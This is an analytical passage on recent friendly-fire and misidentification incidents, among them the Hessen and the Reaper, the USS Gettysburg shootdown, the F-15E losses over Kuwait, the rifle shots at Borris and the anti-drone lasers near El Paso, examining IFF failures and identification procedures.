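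Crews do not seem to have become much better at recognising mistakes. When the Army tested new software and a redesigned command post in 2006, Hawley found that simulated friendly-fire shootings were still "all-too-frequent", which he blamed partly on inadequate training. The Army later taught operators to question the software's classifications and included incidents like those of 2003 in their lessons, but it did not lengthen the courses much and often moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar mistakes were still occurring in tests, especially when operators faced situations they had not trained for.

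## Friendly aircraft fired on in the Red Sea and over Kuwait, 2024 to 2026

Between February 2024 and December 2026, friendly forces in the Middle East fired on at least seven American aircraft. Five crashed, but everyone aboard survived. As far as public accounts show, a person decided to fire each time, so these incidents are evidence about identification more than about automatic weapons. They involved a drone that wasn't responding to IFF signals, a ship that couldn't read IFF replies, and allies who didn't know where each other's aircraft were.

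### The Hessen and the Reaper

In November 2023 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles. Germany sent the air-defence frigate Hessen to join Operation Aspides, a European Union mission to protect shipping. The Hessen had been there only a few days when it detected an unknown drone on the evening of 26 February 2024, with at least 15 merchant ships nearby. (A US official quoted by Sprenger, an editor at Defense News, gave the date as 27 February.)

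DW's *Red Sea crisis* (2024) and Stenzel and Posey's *Analyzing the German Frigate Hessen’s Near-Miss of a U.S. Drone* describe what the crew did:

1. They detected the drone by radar and tracked it.
2. They received no IFF reply from it.
3. They asked allied forces whether the drone was theirs.
4. No ally claimed it.
5. They classified it as hostile.
6. The captain decided to attack, and the ship fired two SM-2 anti-aircraft missiles.

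The target was an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large surveillance drone that can also carry weapons. Its IFF transponder was off. TWZ's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones* cites Der Spiegel as reporting that the drone was on a counter-terrorism mission unrelated to protecting ships.

Both missiles missed, and the Reaper continued its mission undamaged. No step in the identification procedure would have saved it if the weapon had worked. The German armed forces blamed a technical fault aboard the frigate. Stenzel and Posey, a German and an American officer who teach at the U.S. Army War College, suspect the fire-control radar. It was designed for use against supersonic bombers, and the Reaper was flying parallel to the ship at perhaps 170 to 200 miles per hour. High missile prices had limited the German Navy to a few carefully prepared test launches in 30 years, so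 nobody had found the problem.

### Why the navy chief called it "textbook"

Vice Admiral Jan Christian Kaack, head of the German Navy, called the crew's actions a "textbook solution" and said he would have done the same. He had a good case, because officials cited by DW said the rules of engagement let the crew treat the drone as hostile if they received "no or a negative response" from allies.

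But those two responses are very different evidence. If a headquarters that knows about every friendly flight replies "not ours", the drone is probably hostile. If the headquarters doesn't answer, or knows about only some of the flights, the crew learns very little. The procedure leads to a missile launch in all these cases.

Accounts differ on what response the Hessen received. Stenzel and Posey write that the crew contacted Combined Task Force 153 in Bahrain, which led Operation Prosperity Guardian, the American-run mission in the same waters. They infer from the task force's response that the crew had to classify the drone as hostile. The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone* quotes a German defence spokesman saying that communication with allies "didn't work", but TWZ reports the same words as being about the missiles. A German official quoted by Bruxelles2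 (2024), a European defence news site, complained that allied operations centres had provided no information about the drone.

The Hessen was working for the EU, the headquarters it called was working for the American-led shipping mission, and the Reaper was part of a third operation. Stenzel and Posey think the headquarters either didn't know about the Reaper or couldn't mention it because the drone's mission was classified.

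Asking allies was supposed to catch friendly aircraft that had failed the IFF check. As with a second sensor, this works well only if the two checks fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose 5% of friendly drones fly without IFF, and headquarters fails to recognise 5% of friendly drones. If the failures are independent, only one friendly drone in 400 fails both checks. But a secret mission can cause both failures, because the crew may switch off the transponder and the commanders may tell nobody about the flight. If the same 5% of drones fail each check, one in 20 fails both, and the call to headquarters adds no protection.

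It isn't clear why the Reaper's transponder was off. Its crew may have wanted to hide the drone from the Houthis, who had already shot down two Reapers since November.

The Hessen may have had time to make further calls before firing, since a drone flying at 185 miles per hour takes nearly ten minutes to cover 30 miles. The frigate also had weapons it could have fired later. On the following evening it shot down two Houthi drones at fairly close range, one with its main gun and the other with a short-range missile. But those weapons mainly protect the ship and whatever is close to it. With at least 15 merchant ships in the area, waiting longer would have shifted some of the risk to their crews.

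Better sensors would have helped more than a longer wait. Stenzel and Posey note that some newer systems compare an aircraft's electromagnetic signature with a database, and could have recognised a Reaper even with its transponder off. The Houthis weren't flying Reapers, so a match would have been positive evidence that the aircraft was friendly. The German Navy had been trying to fill this gap since 2006, but the modernisation it ordered in 2021 will not be complete before 2027.

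A cheaper improvement would be to agree in advance that a headquarters can answer "don't shoot" without explaining why. Stenzel and Posey recommend preparing workarounds for information that allies can't share, though they don't specify this one. Without some such workaround, a crew can follow the procedure perfectly and still fire on a friendly aircraft, and more training in the same procedure won't help.

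### The Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

Early on 22 December 2024 local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. IFF could have identified the jets, unlike the Reaper, but the Gettysburg's IFF equipment was faulty and the crew on watch didn't know it.

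The Gettysburg commanded the air defence of the Truman's group of ships. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had returned to the Red Sea only three days earlier and had operated with the group on just seven of the previous 45 days. Its crew had not helped plan that day's air strikes on Yemen, so they knew less than they should have about which friendly aircraft would be flying.

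Air Force Times gives a timeline from the 152-page investigation that the Navy released in December 2025. The times below are in GMT, so the date was still 21 December. Some details come from TWZ and The Washington Times (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The strike group launches its planned attack on Yemen |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share positions, is down |
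| Later in the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles. Commanders reassign some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprises the Gettysburg's captain |
| As the jets return | A new watch takes over on the Gettysburg, unaware of the IFF fault. The crew believe that all friendly aircraft have landed, and the two Super Hornets are labelled "unknown" |
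| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires one SM-2 at each jet |
| 11:25 p.m. | The strike group's lawyer notices friendly tracks where the supposed missile should be. A voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
| Nearly 11:30 p.m. | The group's battle watch captain has still not ordered a ceasefire |

The first jet's pilot and weapons officer thought the missile was chasing a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected, and it hit the empty jet. Rescuers recovered them both.

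The second crew had refuelled from that jet shortly before. They saw it explode, then watched another missile turn towards them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and was about to eject when he saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire at it.

### When the shooter's IFF is broken

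The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently. Sometimes it displayed out-of-date replies or didn't match replies to the radar tracks that the ships were sharing. Sometimes it didn't show replies in Mode 5, the encrypted mode that replaced the unreliable Mode 4 of 2003. Link 16 had also been dropping out for days. Either system could have shown that the jets were friendly.

An intermittent IFF fault is in one respect more dangerous than a complete failure, which a crew will probably notice because no aircraft are replying. When some friendly aircraft still appear correctly, the crew has reason to think that the equipment works and that an aircraft that doesn't reply is not friendly.

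How much a missing reply is worth depends on the health of the receiver as well as the transponder. Let *q* be the chance that the ship's IFF isn't working and *e* the chance that a friendly aircraft's own equipment fails. The share of friendly aircraft that appear silent is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*e*. If *e* is 1% and hostile aircraft never produce a valid reply, the results are:

| Chance that the ship's IFF isn't working | Share of friendly aircraft that appear silent | Silence multiplies the odds of hostility by |
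|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 100 |
| 10% | 11% | 9 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 2 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

These invented numbers illustrate how badly the Gettysburg's watch could have misjudged the evidence. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Anyone who believed this would read the screen as if the first row applied, when the correct row was much further down.

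A ship can test for this fault by sending an IFF signal to an aircraft it already knows is friendly, such as its own helicopter. If the reply doesn't appear on the screen, the crew should stop treating a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is hostile until somebody fixes the fault. The crew would have to repeat the test, because it would miss a fault that had briefly cleared, and each watch would have to tell the next the result.

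The Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage that night while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar too. The carrier and the cruiser gave the returning crews conflicting information.

The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed probably made matters worse, because it implied that anything still flying towards the carrier was hostile or at least not American. This was a form of procedural identification, and it failed because the crew had lost count. The crew couldn't have spotted the mistake from the jets' course, since an aircraft landing on a carrier must fly towards it, as an anti-ship missile does. The Tornado's descent towards its base had caused similar confusion in 2003.

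### The captain and the software

The investigators held the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, responsible. They concluded that his decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent" and was wrong given all the information available to him. They wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team was unable to help him regain it. The Navy had relieved Hodges of command in January 2025.

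The investigators blamed the captain, even though his equipment gave him false information, because they concluded that he could have understood and reduced the problems with both the equipment and the crew. The IFF had been failing for weeks, and several people who stood watch on the ship knew it. According to The Washington Times, the report also found "multiple data points" that should have indicated that the jets were friendly. A captain who knew that his IFF was unreliable would have had a strong reason to look for such evidence before firing.

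Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, also faulted himself, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group. The Navy then found that the IFF problem affected other types of ship, and a Navy officer told reporters that it was "across the board". More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting, so other captains could have been relying on similarly faulty information.

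Between the shootdown and December 2025, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that the Gettysburg and many other warships use. It also started 15 training initiatives. The officers who described this work praised the speed of the software repairs but indicated that some were not yet complete.

The Navy's short summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (people challenging a doubtful decision) and a lack of cohesion in the group. It doesn't mention IFF or Link 16, so a reader of the summary alone could miss the equipment problem. Better teamwork would certainly have helped, particularly if the old watch had told the new one about the fault, but the ship's IFF system would still have sometimes failed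 to show friendly aircraft.

A more automatic defence might have fired at the third jet too. With the same IFF data and the same "unknown" labels, its software would have had no better grounds for holding fire. But software could also check the IFF system continuously and warn every new watch when it was unreliable, which would be a good use of automation even if a person made the final decision.

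### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later, shortly after 7 a.m. local time, three American F-15E Strike Eagle fighters crashed in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely.

U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, published the first official account the same day, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). It stated that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. The cause was under investigation.

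The Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet had shot down all three jets, citing three people familiar with the initial reports. Early rumours had blamed a Patriot battery, and many readers would take "air defenses" to mean missiles on the ground. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (The Aviationist, 2026) notes that Air & Space Forces Magazine published an account similar to the Journal's, also from people familiar with the matter. The two publications may have spoken to some of the same people, so the second account may not be independent confirmation.

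Videos support the newspaper's version. *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes footage, probably genuine but unconfirmed, that shows a Hornet and a burning F-15E close together in a clear sky. The damage suggests small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. Such missiles don't need radar to find their target, so the American crews may have had no warning.

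CENTCOM's statement could still be accurate, because a country's air defences can include fighters. But a pilot a short distance away in daylight can see the aircraft, which ought to be the best available check when identifying it, while the crew of a missile battery sees a symbol on a screen.

A former Hornet pilot told Newdick, "I have genuinely no idea how someone could make this mistake". His best suggestion was that a ground controller had directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft and the Kuwaiti pilot then saw what he expected to see, but the former pilot found even this barely plausible. An accidental launch might explain one loss but hardly three. Newdick also mentions speculation that the Kuwaiti pilot attacked deliberately, which he considers possible but hard to believe.

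The pilot more likely made one judgement about the whole group of three friendly jets than identified each one separately. If he had already decided that the first F-15E was Iranian, he would probably have assumed the same about its companions, so the main thing to explain is the first mistake. Newdick thinks it highly improbable that a pilot would mistake three friendly jets for enemies, one after another, which would be right if the pilot had identified each jet separately.

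Visual identification has failed before. In 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by sight over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people. In Kuwait, the pilot also had some reason to expect enemy aircraft. That same week, a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers on their way to attack an air base.

In an interview on state television on 17 June, Iranian pilots said they had flown two F-5 fighters to attack Camp Buehring, a US Army base in Kuwait, and that their intrusion had caused the confusion (Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*). They had an obvious interest in claiming some of the credit. Their account would explain why the Kuwaitis were looking for Iranian jets, but not why a pilot chose three F-15Es, which are much larger than F-5s.

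The public record contains no final finding on the cause. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire and relies on CENTCOM's statement from March. The accounts above do not establish whether the Hornet sent an IFF signal or whether the F-15Es replied, so it is too early to blame broken IFF equipment. The evidence shows only that Kuwait and the United States had no working technical or human arrangement that morning that stopped one ally from firing on the other.

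On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after drone and missile attacks by Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The pilot survived. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment was that the pilot ejected because another American aircraft had targeted the jet (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). An unnamed US official confirmed that American forces had fired on it (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). CENTCOM has not explained how the mistake happened, and it was still unclear whether a weapon had hit the F-16 directly.

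At the same time, the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting".

### The drone that hit Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, four weeks before the Hessen fired on the Reaper, an attack drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia got through American defences and hit Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan near the Syrian border. It killed three American soldiers and injured more than 40 other people.

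Early press reports, citing unnamed US officials, said that the attacking drone had arrived at about the same time as an American drone returning to the base, and that the defenders had confused the two. Within days, other officials said instead that the base had never detected the attacking drone, possibly because it flew too low. Mistaken identity is therefore not an established explanation.

The crew of the Gettysburg took an unknown aircraft for an enemy because they believed all their own aircraft had landed. If the early reports were right, the defenders at Tower 22 in Jordan made the opposite mistake because they were expecting one of their own drones. Both groups would have been judging what they saw by where they thought friendly aircraft should be.

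A stricter identification rule might have prevented that error. The defenders could have required the returning drone to send a coded signal, or to follow a set route at a set time. They could also have counted the tracks, because if one drone is due and two appear, at least one of them is something else. But stricter rules can also misidentify friendly aircraft. An American drone that had a faulty radio, or that arrived early because of a strong tailwind, would become a target.

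If the base never detected the drone, no identification rule would have mattered, because such a rule can work only on objects that the sensors have found. In that case, ordering the defenders to fire on every unidentified drone would have put American drones at greater risk without saving the three soldiers. They would have needed a radar that could detect drones at lower altitudes, or a second sensor to cover the gap.

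The attack killed three people, while the mistaken shots at American aircraft between 2024 and 2026 killed nobody. Much of that difference was luck. Nine of the 11 people aboard the American aircraft ejected in time, and a missile narrowly missed the other two. In 2003, Patriot missiles killed all three people aboard the two jets they hit.

The right amount of evidence also depends on who could be aboard if the identification is wrong. Suppose a hostile drone that gets through kills 0.3 people on average, for example because one in ten kills three. Firing on a friendly drone kills nobody. Even if one in 1,000 apparent friendly drones is really a light aircraft with four people aboard, firing on a friendly target kills 0.004 people on average. Counting lives alone, the defender should fire if the chance that the target is hostile is above about 1.3%.

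Now suppose the object could be a friendly two-seat jet, and that on average one of the two people aboard would die. If the hostile drone is no more dangerous than before, the chance that the target is hostile has to be above about 77% to justify firing. (A missile that could sink a ship would bring this figure down a long way.)

These invented numbers strengthen Kaack's defence of the Hessen, if its crew had good reason to be sure the aircraft was uncrewed. They also show why a missing IFF reply can justify firing at a slow drone but not at a possible jet. Neither calculation includes the price of the aircraft, the danger from falling wreckage, or the chance that allies will stop trusting each other enough to share airspace.

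## Shots at suspected drones in Denmark and Texas, 2025 and 2026

In peacetime, nearly everything in the sky is harmless, so a drone defence has far more chances to fire at the wrong thing than a warship under attack. In September 2025, soldiers in Denmark fired rifles at a suspected drone as an airliner passed overhead. In February 2026, border officers in Texas reportedly fired a military laser at a party balloon, and about two weeks later the military shot down a border agency's drone there. As far as public accounts show, people decided to fire in all three cases, and nobody was hurt.

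### Forty-three shots at Borris

Air traffic at Copenhagen airport stopped for four hours on 22 September 2025 after reports of drones. More reports soon came from other airports and military sites. On 27 September, Defence Command Denmark confirmed in *Regarding drones over Denmark* that personnel had seen drones at several of the armed forces' facilities the night before.

A Danish unit was guarding Ukrainian trainees staying at Borris, an army camp and firing range in western Jutland. According to Grimnes (2026), in *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer*, the first sighting was of a drone about 30 metres up, shining a light on a building. Soon afterwards the guards reported several more drones and fired nine shots without hitting any. On the evening of 28 September they fired 43 shots.

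The fullest early account is Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), which the Defence Command completed in June 2026. It gives this sequence:

1. At about 20.05, an employee noticed a flying object. Shortly afterwards somebody checked it on Flight Radar, a service that displays the positions aircraft broadcast, and found a commercial aircraft at 2,800 metres.
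2. At about 20.15, people in several parts of the camp saw an object over it. Witnesses put its height at 150 to 200 metres, and some said it filled most or all of a rifle sight.
3. At about 20.20, once the object had passed the camp and was over the firing range, soldiers fired at it with their rifles on the duty officer's order.

The Defence Command stressed that the sky was clear, that the soldiers were experienced, and that they had watched the target for about five minutes. It had also checked air traffic and found no relevant flight over Borris at 20.20. It therefore thought the soldiers were unlikely to have fired at a crewed aircraft by mistake.

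### The message sent at 20.09

That conclusion relied heavily on the time of the shots, and the Danish broadcaster TV 2 found evidence that the time was wrong. sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) summarises TV 2's findings. Helge Madsen, who lives nearby, wrote in a message at 20.09, "They just shot at a plane over the Borris camp". He and his wife had seen an object with flashing lights cross the military area shortly before hearing the shots. Another witness, Michael Knuhtsen, saw the aircraft at 20.05 and rang the police at 20.15 to report gunfire and a suspected drone.

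According to flight data, a Dash 8-400 propeller airliner belonging to the Norwegian company Widerøe was directly over the camp between 20.06 and 20.07, on its way to Billund airport.

The message is good evidence of when the soldiers fired, because Madsen's phone recorded the time and he had no reason to expect anyone to dispute it. It is much weaker evidence of what they fired at, because Madsen saw an aircraft and then heard shots but probably couldn't see where the rifles were pointing. Widerøe called the new information disturbing and expected the Danish authorities to respond (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026, *Flyselskab reagerer på nye detaljer fra naboer, der hørte skud i dronesagen*).

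### The army's correction

On 1 October 2026 the head of the army, Major General Peter Boysen, admitted that his soldiers had fired while the airliner was passing. B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026) reports that the army now places the shots between 20.06 and 20.08. The army bases this on a video that an employee made at 20.06, which he estimates was just before the shots, and on a phone company's record of a call at 20.07.57, which it thinks came after them.

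| | June 2026 account | October 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the shots | About 20.20 | Between 20.06 and 20.08 |
| Where the airliner was | Already gone | Passing over |
| What the soldiers fired at | A suspected drone | One or more objects, probably drones |
| Why it wasn't the airliner | No relevant flight was overhead at the time | The soldiers fired in another direction, and their bullets couldn't have reached it |

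The army had settled on 20.06 to 20.08 before November 2025, then changed the time to 20.20 in a report that month. The October statement gives no reason for the change. Boysen called the error regrettable and took responsibility for it.

Both sides now agree that the soldiers fired 43 shots, the airliner was overhead, and no bullet hit it, but they still disagree about the target. In B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender fejl men afviser skud mod fly* (2026), the soldiers insist that they "under no circumstances" fired at an aeroplane. The defence minister, Jeppe Bruus, accepts their account.

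### Drone or airliner?

The army's best evidence is that several soldiers agree about what they saw and which way they fired. The soldiers also knew that aeroplanes flew over the camp. The employee who made the 20.06 video judged that the object in it was a propeller plane, so at least one person there recognised the airliner as an aeroplane.

But the army's own map suggests that the soldiers may have mistaken the airliner for a drone. Metabunk's *Copenhagen airport closure due to reported drone activity*, a discussion on a forum whose members investigate odd sightings, reproduces the map from the October press conference. The map shows a "fixed-wing object" flying over the camp beside the airliner's path, in the same direction. Forum members ask why soldiers watching that part of the sky so closely would not have reported two aircraft. According to Militarnyi's *Hybrid War Against Ourselves*,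 journalists at the broadcaster DR found that the airliner's lights and the sound of its propellers matched the soldiers' descriptions.

The witnesses' description of the object's size suggests that their estimate of its height was wrong, but doesn't establish what the object was. If the rifle sight had a field of view 7 degrees wide, which is typical at fourfold magnification, an object that filled the view at 150 to 200 metres would be 18 to 24 metres across, roughly the wingspan of a Reaper. A small drone would look far smaller. So would the airliner, whose wingspan of about 28 metres would take up about a twelfth of the view at 2,700 metres. Either the witnesses remembered the size wrongly, perhaps because bright lights look larger at night, or a very large object flew low over a Danish army camp without being photographed.

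The five-minute observation is consistent with either an airliner or a drone. A plane flying at 450 kilometres an hour covers nearly 40 kilometres in that time, and on a clear night its lights could be visible for much of the way.

The army argues that the airliner was out of range. It says the ammunition could rise to about 1,900 metres at most, while the airliner was at 2,100 metres and came no closer to the soldiers than about 2,700. (The earlier figure of 2,800 metres for its height may differ partly because it was descending.) This is open to dispute, since a gunsmith whom TV 2 interviewed put the maximum reach of Danish army rifles at 3,000 metres in ideal conditions. If the army is right, the passengers were in no danger from the bullets. But the soldiers could still have been aiming at the airliner, because a soldier who believes that some lights are 200 metres up will not know that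 they are out of range.

The published evidence includes no picture or radar track of a second aircraft. The match in time, path and direction makes the airliner the simpler explanation, but does not prove that the soldiers mistook it for a drone.

### How a transmitting aircraft can fail the test

The airliner was broadcasting its identity and position, and somebody at the camp looked it up. Under the procedure set out at the start of this reference, the defence holds its fire when an aircraft sends a valid signal. If the soldiers did aim at the airliner, the question is why its signal did not prevent that.

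A signal protects an aircraft only if the defenders connect it with the object they are looking at. The witnesses at Borris thought their object was no more than 200 metres up, but the airliner's broadcast gave its height as 2,800 metres. Anyone who compared those figures would conclude that there were two aircraft, the airliner and an intruder that was not transmitting. A rule that permits fire on aircraft that fail to transmit would then have allowed defenders to shoot at the airliner, even though it was transmitting.

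Radar would probably have prevented this, because it measures distance. A radar track at 2,800 metres would have matched the broadcast, and a drone, if there was one, might have appeared as a second track. The soldiers had only their eyes and their sights, which give direction but not distance. In its June summary, the Defence Command lists equipment to measure the distance to an object, by day and at night, among its forces' needs.

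The duty officer could forbid shooting upwards whenever a civil aircraft is broadcasting from nearby, even if the soldiers think they have seen a drone. This rule would be simpler because nobody would have to identify the target. At Borris it would have delayed the shots by a minute or two. That could be too long if a drone is diving at a barracks, but the object in the army's account had already flown past the camp.

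### Sightings that turned out to be aircraft

The soldiers at Borris had good reason to expect drones because the authorities had been confirming them all week. A minister told a committee of the Danish parliament that there was no doubt about recent drone activity over Denmark, including over military areas. Later investigations found much weaker evidence of this activity.

Armed forces units sent in nearly 200 reports between 22 September and 6 October 2025. The Defence Command writes that the reports varied in quality and that very probably not all of them concerned drones. One object could have been a glider. It still concludes from soldiers' observations and technical information that drones were present in several cases. In two of its published examples, personnel also saw the objects with thermal equipment. In another, personnel tried jamming and fired a shotgun at suspected drones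 over an air base, but nobody found a crashed drone afterwards.

In June 2026, B.T.'s *Medie* (2026) reported that eight of Denmark's 12 police districts had concluded their investigations, and that none could say with certainty that illegal drones had flown in its district. The police in southern Jutland had quickly established that some of the reports almost certainly did not involve a drone. After nine months, the Copenhagen police could neither confirm nor rule out drones over the airport (Poulsen, 2026, *Politiet fortryder formulering om droner*).

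Police did explain one of the airport sightings. According to sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn't* (2026), an airport worker saw bright white lights and was certain they came from drones, although she had never seen a real one. Police interviewed her four times and had experts analyse a colleague's phone video. They concluded that the large light was a training plane from Roskilde, which had permission to be there, and that a small zigzagging light was a reflection inside the camera lens.

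These results do not rule out drones over Denmark. A small drone that flies away leaves little evidence, and the police in south-eastern Jutland said they could neither confirm nor dismiss the reports in their district. It is also unclear what share of the reports were ordinary aircraft, because no authority has published a full breakdown. Karsten Marrup, who heads the Danish military academy's centre for air and space operations, has said only that a significant portion were.

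New Jersey had a similar wave of sightings in late 2024. By mid-December the FBI had received more than 5,000 reports of drones, which produced about 100 leads. In a joint statement on 16 December, the FBI, the FAA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon attributed the sightings so far to lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars, but gave no figures for each.

A surge in reports is poor evidence of a surge in drones. The Danish armed forces put extra soldiers on watch after the airport closed, and reports rose over the same period. If each guard mistakes one aeroplane a week for a drone, increasing the guard from 10 soldiers to 100 raises the number of false reports from 10 a week to 100, even if the number of drones stays the same. The Defence Command admits that it had no clear picture of how much drone activity was normal over its bases, so it couldn't judge precisely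 how far the situation had changed.

Until 29 September 2025, the Danish armed forces filed reports of suspected drones under the heading "drone incident", even when nobody had verified that the object was a drone. This made it harder to notice that a sighting was unconfirmed. They then changed the heading to "report of aerial observation", and from 30 September they used a new method to judge how likely each object was to be a drone. The Borris shots came the evening before the heading changed.

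### A laser and a party balloon in El Paso

Drones are common on the border between Texas and Mexico. According to Crellin (2026), in *El Paso flights resume after anti-drone laser testing*, US officials detected more than 27,000 within 500 metres of the whole Mexican border in the last half of 2024, or nearly 150 a day. Smugglers use them to carry drugs and watch border patrols. An officer there who sees a small object in the air has much better grounds to suspect a hostile drone than a guard in Jutland.

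In February 2026, the Pentagon allowed officers of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) to use a military anti-drone laser near Fort Bliss, an army base beside El Paso. Late on 10 February, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suddenly ordered the city's airspace closed for 10 days, but reopened it within hours. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said the FAA and the military had dealt with an incursion by a cartel drone and that "the threat has been neutralized".

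Other officials soon contradicted him, and also each other:

- An unnamed official told NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) that CBP had shot down a suspected cartel drone, which now appeared to be a party balloon made of Mylar, a shiny plastic film. CBS News also had sources who said that the laser brought down a balloon.
- The Intercept (2026) spoke to two officials. One said the laser may have damaged or disabled a cartel drone, and the other said that it destroyed a party balloon.
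- Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reported two weeks later that the laser had not hit a target at all.

If the officers fired more than once, some of these accounts could be compatible. The beam may also have hit a balloon without bringing it down. Accounts also differ on who was in charge. Crellin's sources say the Army went ahead without FAA approval, while NPR's official says the officers who fired were from CBP. The report of a balloon is well supported, but the government has not confirmed it. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said her government had no information about drones at the border.

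An identification rule would not have protected a balloon, which has no radio, flight plan or operator. The balloon would have failed every check that might have led the defence to hold fire, and the rule would have allowed the shot after the waiting period. Neither a more accurate receiver nor better compliance with the law on Remote ID would have helped.

The defence has to recognise the balloon before it applies the rule. At close range, radar can help by showing whether the object has rotors. A loose balloon drifts with the air, so its speed and direction should match the wind at that height, whereas a drone can hover or fly against the wind. An operator with a wind measurement could check this in half a minute. A drone flying downwind might occasionally pass for a balloon, but that risk is tolerable for a smuggler's drone carrying a camera or a package.

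### Why the airspace closed

Officials told reporters that the FAA closed El Paso's airspace because it was worried about the laser, not because of the mistake about the balloon. The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to meet on 20 February to discuss the risk to air traffic, but the laser was fired before then. The Week's *El Paso airspace closure tied to FAA-Pentagon standoff* quotes the Wall Street Journal's explanation that powerful lasers can temporarily blind or distract pilots, particularly during take-off and landing. The danger would have been the same if the target had been a real cartel drone.

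The closure did more harm than the shot. Airlines cancelled flights, and medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, New Mexico, about 45 miles away. El Paso's mayor said nobody had consulted the city, the airport or the hospitals. Firing near a busy airport can therefore cause serious disruption even when the defence identifies its target correctly.

Mark Ditlevson, then the nominee for a senior Pentagon post in homeland defence, defended the Pentagon to senators. He said 14 months of coordination had preceded the event and the law did not require the FAA's approval, according to a letter from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office (2026). Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, replied that the same law requires the two agencies to assess the risk to the airspace first. The FAA said the Pentagon had not supplied the data for such an assessment. The FAA's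 head, Bryan Bedford, told lawmakers in a closed briefing that "it was not well coordinated".

Both could be telling the truth, since two agencies can meet for 14 months without one giving the other what it needs. On 13 March, Duckworth asked the inspectors general of the defence, transportation and homeland security departments to investigate both Texas incidents together. The administration had said the incidents were classified, which makes it harder for outsiders to establish even what the laser hit.

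### The border agency's own drone

In late February, the military made a clearer mistake when it used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles south-east of El Paso. Members of Congress said the drone belonged to CBP, the agency whose officers had reportedly used the laser near Fort Bliss two weeks earlier. The Associated Press dates the shot to 26 February, but *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico* (Shepardson, 2026) gives 25 February. The FAA closed more airspace, this time without affecting commercial flights.

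The Pentagon, the FAA and CBP said in a joint statement that the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone inside military airspace, far from populated areas and commercial aircraft. They said they were working together "in an unprecedented fashion" and would cooperate more closely to prevent such incidents.

It is not clear from public accounts whether the drone was broadcasting Remote ID. It may well not have been, since government agencies can get permission to fly without it. In that case, a rule based on open identity signals would not have distinguished it from a cartel drone.

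The rule's next check, against known friendly flights, could have saved the CBP drone, but that check works only if the agency flying the drone tells the agency with the weapon. The crew of the German frigate Hessen faced the same problem with the American Reaper, but they had a better excuse because they were asking about another country's secret mission during a conflict. In Texas, two parts of the same government were patrolling the same stretch of border. CBP could have sent the laser crew a list of its flights each morning, posted an officer with a radio beside them, or fitted its drones with a coded signal similar to IFF.

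The drone's presence in military airspace probably made it look more suspicious. Presence in a closed zone is useful evidence against an aircraft only if everyone with a legitimate reason to fly there has told the defenders. CBP operates all along the border, so its drones were among the friendly aircraft most likely to appear there.

### Lasers after the safety agreement

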